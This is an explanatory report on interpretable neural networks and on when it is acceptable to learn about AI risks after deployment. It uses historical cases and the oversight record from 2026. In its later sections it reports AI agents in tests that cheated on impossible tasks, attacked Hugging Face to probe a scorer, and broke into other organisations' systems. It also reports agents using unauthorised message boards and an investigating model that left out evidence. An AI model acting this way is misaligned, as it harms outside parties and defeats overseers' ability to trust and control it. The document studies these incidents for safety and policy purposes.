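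A second circuit decides whether to close one square bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in ten fragments of text give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in ten. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close too few brackets at the end of a long nested list, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Using the mechanism to predict a failure before seeing it is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit.

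These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros waste most of that speed. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day.

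Researchers hope to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In a first attempt, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with extra stages that translated between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the change for the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark.

### How much of a sparse model people can read

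A few clear circuits don't show that the whole model is readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had an AI model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then checked the rule on new text.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
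|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| A second sparse model | 9.6% |
| An ordinary model with the same layout as the second | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another ordinary model | 0.4% |

The middle two rows are the fairest comparison and suggest that sparsity helps a lot. But 85% of the remaining weights in OpenAI's model had no short rule that held up, and even a rule for when a weight matters doesn't fully explain what the weight does.

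Limiting how many neurons are active at once may be a more efficient way to make a network readable than limiting connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons, but only eight per layer can be active at once. Given a description of a neuron, an AI model was right 87% of the time about whether new text would activate it, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

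For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's confidence in "eat" as the next word. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that the active neurons can be cut from 64 to eight without increasing the loss if the layers are made only about 2.3 times as wide. That is encouraging, but the ratio may not hold for a large model trained on much more than children's stories.

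Researchers may also be able to make a model more readable after ordinary training. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) proposes extra training that concentrates the circuit behind a particular behaviour.

### Concepts in a larger language model

The most ambitious of these projects is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights from a company called Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a library of 33,732 concepts and used an AI model to label about 11 billion short passages of training text with them. An ordinary kind of network reads the text, and a concept stage then breaks its result into three parts before the model chooses words:

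score for a word = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learns the unnamed concepts, about 100,000 of them, on its own during training. The remainder is whatever the concepts leave out. The sum is exact for every word the model writes, so nobody has to estimate afterwards how much the concept "football" contributed to the word "goal".

Named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the scores. Because this figure includes the unnamed concepts, it doesn't measure how much of the model people understand. If the named concepts contributed 3 to a word's score, the unnamed ones 1 and the remainder 0.5, the figure would be 89%. Swapping the named and unnamed contributions would leave it unchanged. The names seem reasonable. In a small blind test, people thought the AI-written names fitted lists of typical words better than names other people had written.

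The trade-off for readability was much smaller in Steerling than in OpenAI's sparse models. Steerling scored within about 10% of the average for similar open models that used two to 16 times as much computing. In smaller experiments, the loss of ability from adding the concept stage did not grow with model size, and most measures of readability improved.

One reason the restriction does little harm is that it applies only near the end of the network. The concept stage makes up about 4% of the model's weights. It can show that "football" raised the score of "goal", but not how the rest of the network identified football as the topic. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

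They also had to guard against leakage, in which the model relies on information hidden in its estimates of the named concepts. For at least half of the training examples, they replaced those estimates with the labels. Even so, the named and unnamed concepts became entangled late in the main training run, meaning they partly encoded the same information. The finished model had less entanglement.

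### Are these parts like modules?

Engineers can understand a modular program one part at a time because each part hides its details behind an interface. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, argue that no mainstream method gives neural networks a structure that people can take apart and engineer at every level. The newer designs come closer, but only in some respects:

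| | Modular program | Steerling's named concepts | Circuits in a sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the parts? | Engineers | People and AI models, before training | Training |
| Does the interface hold for every input? | Yes, if it is complete and the code is correct | The sum does, but the names may not | Researchers have checked it mainly on chosen tasks |
| Can someone replace a part safely? | Usually, if the interface stays the same | Only with tests for side effects | Only after checking what else uses it |

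Parts chosen in advance can stay the same from one model to the next. *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that when researchers look for concepts after training, only a fraction of the features they find turn up again after retraining. But training still determines how a network uses the concepts it is given, whereas a programmer who creates a storage module also writes the code inside it.

For interfaces, the exact sum in Steerling is a guarantee, because it follows from the design and holds for every input. The guarantee doesn't cover what the concepts mean. A value labelled "sports" could also contain information about gender, and the sum would still be exact. Gao and colleagues found something similar in the circuit for quotation marks, where some parts kept the same meaning across all the training text and others didn't.

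Replacing a component is the hardest test of a readable network. The main components of that circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Anyone who replaced a component would have to find out what the other 32 do. When the Steerling team subtracted a concept about publishing from the model's scores, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They fixed this by letting the subtraction lower scores but not raise them. A late version of the model also didn't respond reliably when they turned concepts up or down, partly because its training had never included such changes.

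### Designing the system around the model

Engineers can also design for understanding without changing the network. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* treats human understanding as a goal in its own right, even when an AI model can produce and check results better than people can. Engineers would first write down who needs to understand what, and why. They would then design the work surrounding the model to meet those requirements, with shared records that connect producing a result, verifying it, using it and learning from it.

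The proposal includes five patterns for doing this:

- People learn alongside the AI's work without holding it up.
- A separate model explains the subject.
- People explore different goals and compare where they lead.
- Different audiences get their own views of the same evidence.
- Several people share the expertise, and the organisation tests whether they can hand it over to others.

The last pattern addresses Naur's problem of programmers who leave and take their theory of the program with them. The second pattern seems open to Rudin's objection that an explanatory model can be unfaithful. That objection matters less in one of the paper's two cases, an energy technology that an AI model has discovered, because people there mainly want to understand the technology. They can check an explanation of it by experiment, whether or not the explanation matches how the AI model made the discovery.

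The paper's other case concerns public investment decisions, and both cases are hypothetical. They show how the method would change a design, but the paper says they don't establish that it works. The related studies it cites had mixed results. In one, people performed worse on their own after unrestricted help from AI, while in another a structured AI tutor helped people learn. To test the method directly, researchers could give similar teams the same AI system, add these patterns for only some teams, and later ask every team to explain the results and predict what would happen if something changed.

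## When it is acceptable to learn after deployment

Proofs, tests and interpretable networks all leave something unknown when a system goes into use. Whether it is acceptable to learn the rest by using the system is partly a moral question, because failures in the meantime can harm users and sometimes people who don't use it.

### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't foresee its harmful effects well enough to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

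Leaded petrol is an example of a technology that was hard to withdraw once it was in use. Companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines knocking, and carmakers and refineries came to rely on it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. But public-health researchers had warned about the lead in the 1920s, so ignorance explains only part of the delay.

The dilemma gets worse when a technology spreads quickly. If the number of users doubles every t months, and a harmful effect takes d months to appear, then by the time anyone sees it the number of users has grown by a factor of

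2^(d/t)

Suppose a product starts with 10,000 users, doubles its users every three months and has an effect that takes two years to show. By then about 2.6 million people will be using it.

Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose errors they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep alternatives available. He didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) applies much the same reasoning to AI, arguing that the timing of regulation matters as much as its content because some developments are hard to reverse.

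Norbert Wiener's warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which Weizenbaum quoted, concerns a different kind of delay. A machine may act before people can criticise it, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, however well he understands cars. Wiener argued that if people can't interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. One of his examples was a program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel, at draughts. Samuel replied that a machine has no will and only carries out its programmers' intentions. Even if that is true, a machine can still finish the job before anyone notices a mistake in its instructions.

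### The case for trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, thought that people worried too much about acting early and too little about the harm caused by waiting. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he compared anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, with resilience, which means coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them. He objected most to the rule that nobody may try anything until someone has shown it to be safe. People often discover what is safe by trying things, so the rule would prevent them from getting the evidence they need to satisfy it.

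Wildavsky also pointed out that caution can cause deaths. If a new medicine would save 1,000 lives a year, delaying it for two more years of trials would lead to about 2,000 deaths, and nobody could identify the people it would have saved. If a society spends heavily on preventing dangers that never occur, it has less money and knowledge left to deal with the ones it didn't predict. He still favoured anticipation where people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it.

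The philosopher Robert Goodin had already argued, in *No Moral Nukes* (1980), that trial and error is suitable only if the errors will be small and people can recognise and correct them promptly. He thought nuclear power failed this test, partly because radiation may cause cancers years later. Wildavsky replied mainly that many small, separate trials keep the errors small. This works when the harm grows with the size of the trial, but not when a single small trial could cause the full harm.

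Neither of them had much to say about permission. Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher, treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and asks when such an experiment is ethical. His *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) lists 16 conditions, including these:

- There is no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge.
- The experimenters monitor the risks, contain them as far as they reasonably can, and are able and willing to stop.
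- They scale up deliberately and avoid locking society into the technology.
- The people affected know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw.
- A democratically legitimate body has approved it.
- The experimenters can reverse any harm, or else compensate for it.

The condition that the knowledge can't be gained in other ways rules out many cases. For example, OpenAI could have tested its flattering GPT-4o update for sycophancy before release, so it didn't need to learn about the problem from the public. The condition that people can withdraw is hard to meet for any technology that affects bystanders. A pedestrian can opt out of a trial of self-driving cars only by staying at home.

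### Four conditions for learning from failure

Leaving consent aside, learning from failures in use depends on four conditions. The failures must be survivable, meaning the damage is bearable and somebody is left to learn from them. They must be visible, so somebody notices in time. They must be attributable, meaning investigators can trace them to a cause specific enough to act on. And they must be correctable in the copies already in use as well as in the next design.

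| | Airliners | Medicines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivable | Yes, for society | Usually, for society | So far; experts disagree about future models |
| Visible | Almost always, and at once | Sometimes only after years | Companies have missed incidents for months |
| Attributable | Usually | Often only with a controlled study | Partly |
| Correctable | Yes, if regulators act | Yes, but the injuries may be permanent | Yes for a model its maker controls, no for published weights |

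Airliners are the best case for learning after deployment. Regulators can predict a reliability that no test could demonstrate, which is known as the aviation paradox, but only because the industry meets all four conditions. Nobody overlooks a crash, and Downer notes that investigators have searched remote stretches of ocean floor for years to find a cause. Even so, somebody has to act on what they learn. After the first 737 MAX crash, the US regulator told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying, and a second crash killed 157 people.

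People who expect to learn from failures have to plan for them, because how survivable a failure is depends partly on earlier choices. Downer observes that operators often build several nuclear reactors on one site to save money, although at Fukushima trouble at one reactor endangered the others. At the time of that accident, the US regulator's models of fallout extended only 50 miles from a plant.

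The harm a medicine does can be hard to see or hard to trace to the drug. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 doctors in Boston reported on eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer, and the mothers of seven had taken the drug. The harm had gone unseen for about two decades, but eight cases were then enough to identify the cause because young women hardly ever got this cancer.

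The painkiller Vioxx had the opposite problem. Its harm appeared fairly quickly but looked like ordinary illness. In a trial of about 2,600 people, those taking Vioxx had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 for those taking a placebo. A doctor with 20 patients on the drug would expect 0.30 events a year instead of 0.16, too small a difference to notice. Across a million patients, that difference would mean about 7,200 extra events a year. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after five years on the market. Millions of people had taken it by then, but it took a controlled trial to show that the drug caused the harm.

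### Releasing a system in stages

A staged release limits how many people a failure can affect while the makers are still learning. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and watched for misuse of each before releasing the next.

Utah began a more formal version in October 2026. The state lets an AI system from a company called Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and a physician's supervision loosens as the number of patients grows. If the physician recognises every mistake, we can work out the chance that at least one will have turned up by the end of each stage:

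| Patients | What the physician does | If 1 in 100 prescriptions is a mistake | If 1 in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it is issued | 63% | 10% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | 99% | 39% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample | Depends on the sample |

The thresholds are likely to catch common mistakes but not rare ones. That seems reasonable for acne creams, since a rare mistake will usually cause no more than a rash. The same numbers would be much too small for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000. The change at the 100th patient also matters, because after that the physician can no longer stop a bad prescription and can only find out about it later.

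Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that sell high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, still have duties after the sale. They must collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, or within 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. If a system does not comply with the Act, they must correct, disable or recall it.

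These duties to notice, investigate and fix failures closely match three of the four conditions. But the deadlines depend on the company noticing a failure. If a program that screens applicants wrongly rejects one good candidate in 50, each wrongful rejection looks like any other rejection, much as heart attacks among Vioxx patients looked like any other heart attacks. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, on the assumption that harm starts with release.

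### Harm before release

That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to attack software in what should have been a closed environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. An unreleased internal model was responsible for most of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in a summary that the released model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of it.

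The agents were mostly trying to pass their test. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and within about four hours of starting to share information, the agents had found a general way to cheat. They then wrongly expected an automatic scorer to detect the cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to find out how the scorer worked. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

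Nobody outside OpenAI was using the model for its real purpose, so by any ordinary definition this was a test before deployment, but it still affected people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during similar tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the environment wrongly and left it connected.

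Testing before release is still the right way to learn many things about a model. But testing a system that can act on its own can be dangerous, so van de Poel's conditions about containing and stopping an experiment apply to laboratory tests too.

### Seeing and explaining what AI agents did

Anthropic found three of its four cases by searching about 141,000 records of what its models had done. The search missed some relevant records, and the fourth case, from January 2026, came to light only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million records and flagged 9.2 million, which would take a person more than 17 years to read at one a minute without a break. Claude reviewed the flagged records and found no other cases as serious. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by ai.rud.is, mentions that the company also failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its filters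 for chemical and biological weapons.

People increasingly rely on AI models to find out what other AI models have done. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to help read about 1,300 very long records. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the model repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and was too confident, and that some major findings emerged only after OpenAI had supplied more complete data.

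Finding the cause of an incident is harder than finding the incident. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its cases on poor security and on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These faults accurately describe what the models did, but they don't identify what in the training produced that behavior, which an engineer would need to know to prevent it reliably. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on companies to log such incidents and investigate how the agents' motives arose from training, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

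METR's own investigation couldn't do this. OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly over seven days, and excluded the adequacy of its safeguards. The investigators couldn't run the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible way to prevent further harm, but it ruled out the most useful experiments, such as changing the instructions to see whether the agents still attacked. Air crash investigators would not accept such terms, and a LessWrong commenter on the *Brief independent investigation* demanded the kind of access that the US air accident board has. OpenAI did invite METR's team back twice for more data, and Greenblatt considers its release of the agents' raw reasoning an excellent precedent.

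Companies have done rather better at correcting problems. OpenAI said in August that it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Anthropic changed its security practices within a month of disclosing its first three cases. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off or restore an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If the company has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and the company cannot recall them.

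### Whether there will be a second attempt

People disagree most about whether failures of advanced AI will be survivable. OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment" is based on the assumption that most will be. The company releases a series of steadily more capable models, learns from how people use and misuse each one, and gives society time to adapt. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it explained that it had once expected human-level AI to arrive at a single moment. On that view, the only way to practise was to treat weak models with more caution than they needed. By then it expected a continuous series of systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

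One objection is that each release also pressures competitors to release something better, which leaves everyone less time to learn. Another is that a company that profits from releasing models is badly placed to decide when it has learned enough.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on making models behave well. They favour many kinds of defence, of which this is only one, and consider resilience the most neglected. They expect AI to be transformative, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it affects the world. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They argued that when experts disagree deeply about a risk, governments should prefer measures that help no matter which side is right, such as incident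 reporting and better defences against cyberattacks. This position is close to Wildavsky's and, like his, is strongest where there are many separate hazards and none would kill everyone.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers normally learn from their failures, but they think a sufficiently capable AI would be an exception. They argue that people can study an AI safely only while it is too weak to overpower them, but the methods they develop have to work the first time on one that is strong enough to do so. They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the probe on the ground, but they can't retrieve it after launch, and space differs from the ground in ways that matter.

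A simple model makes part of the dispute clearer. Suppose that each serious failure has a chance w of being survivable, independently of the others. The chance of getting k survivable failures to learn from before the first unsurvivable one is

w^k

If 99% of failures are survivable, there is a 90% chance of getting ten lessons before an unsurvivable failure. If 90% are survivable, the chance is only 35%. People who favour learning from deployment tend to think that almost all failures are survivable, or that each lesson raises the share that are.

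Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the model's assumption that the lessons carry over. A weak AI might behave well because it has no chance of succeeding at anything else, and its good behaviour would then be little evidence of how a stronger one would behave. Downer's problem of relevance, whether a test resembles real use, arises here too. Anthropic lists a version of this worry among the limitations in its *Risk Report* (2026), noting that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as AI models get larger.

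The July incident partly supports each side. It was a serious failure that people survived and noticed, and companies changed their practices because of it, as one would expect from OpenAI's policy. But OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so this smaller failure went on for two months without leading to changes that prevented the larger one.

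Kapoor and his co-authors have the stronger argument about most of the harms AI is likely to cause in the near future, including fraud, cyberattacks and bad advice. But resilience is an answer to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim only if society would survive to recover. That depends on whether human institutions would slow a very capable AI down, and nobody can find out by letting the failure happen. People need other evidence that such a system's worst failures would be survivable before they rely on trial and error with it.

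### What an outside review could rule out

Anthropic has tried to assemble such evidence. Its August 2026 report covers models used inside the company as well as those it has released, and treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their makers didn't intend, as "low", up from "very low" six months earlier.

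METR's staff reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

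The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed it, although METR says the company removed nothing and that no conclusions changed. Better access might have made the reviewers more or less confident. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone yet has the methods for a confident answer. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

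A judgment that models are safe because they are not very capable has to be made again whenever they improve. Anthropic's report described its models as of 15 July. In November METR published a second review, with much fuller access, of the section on AI that speeds up AI research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR again found the risk of catastrophe low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
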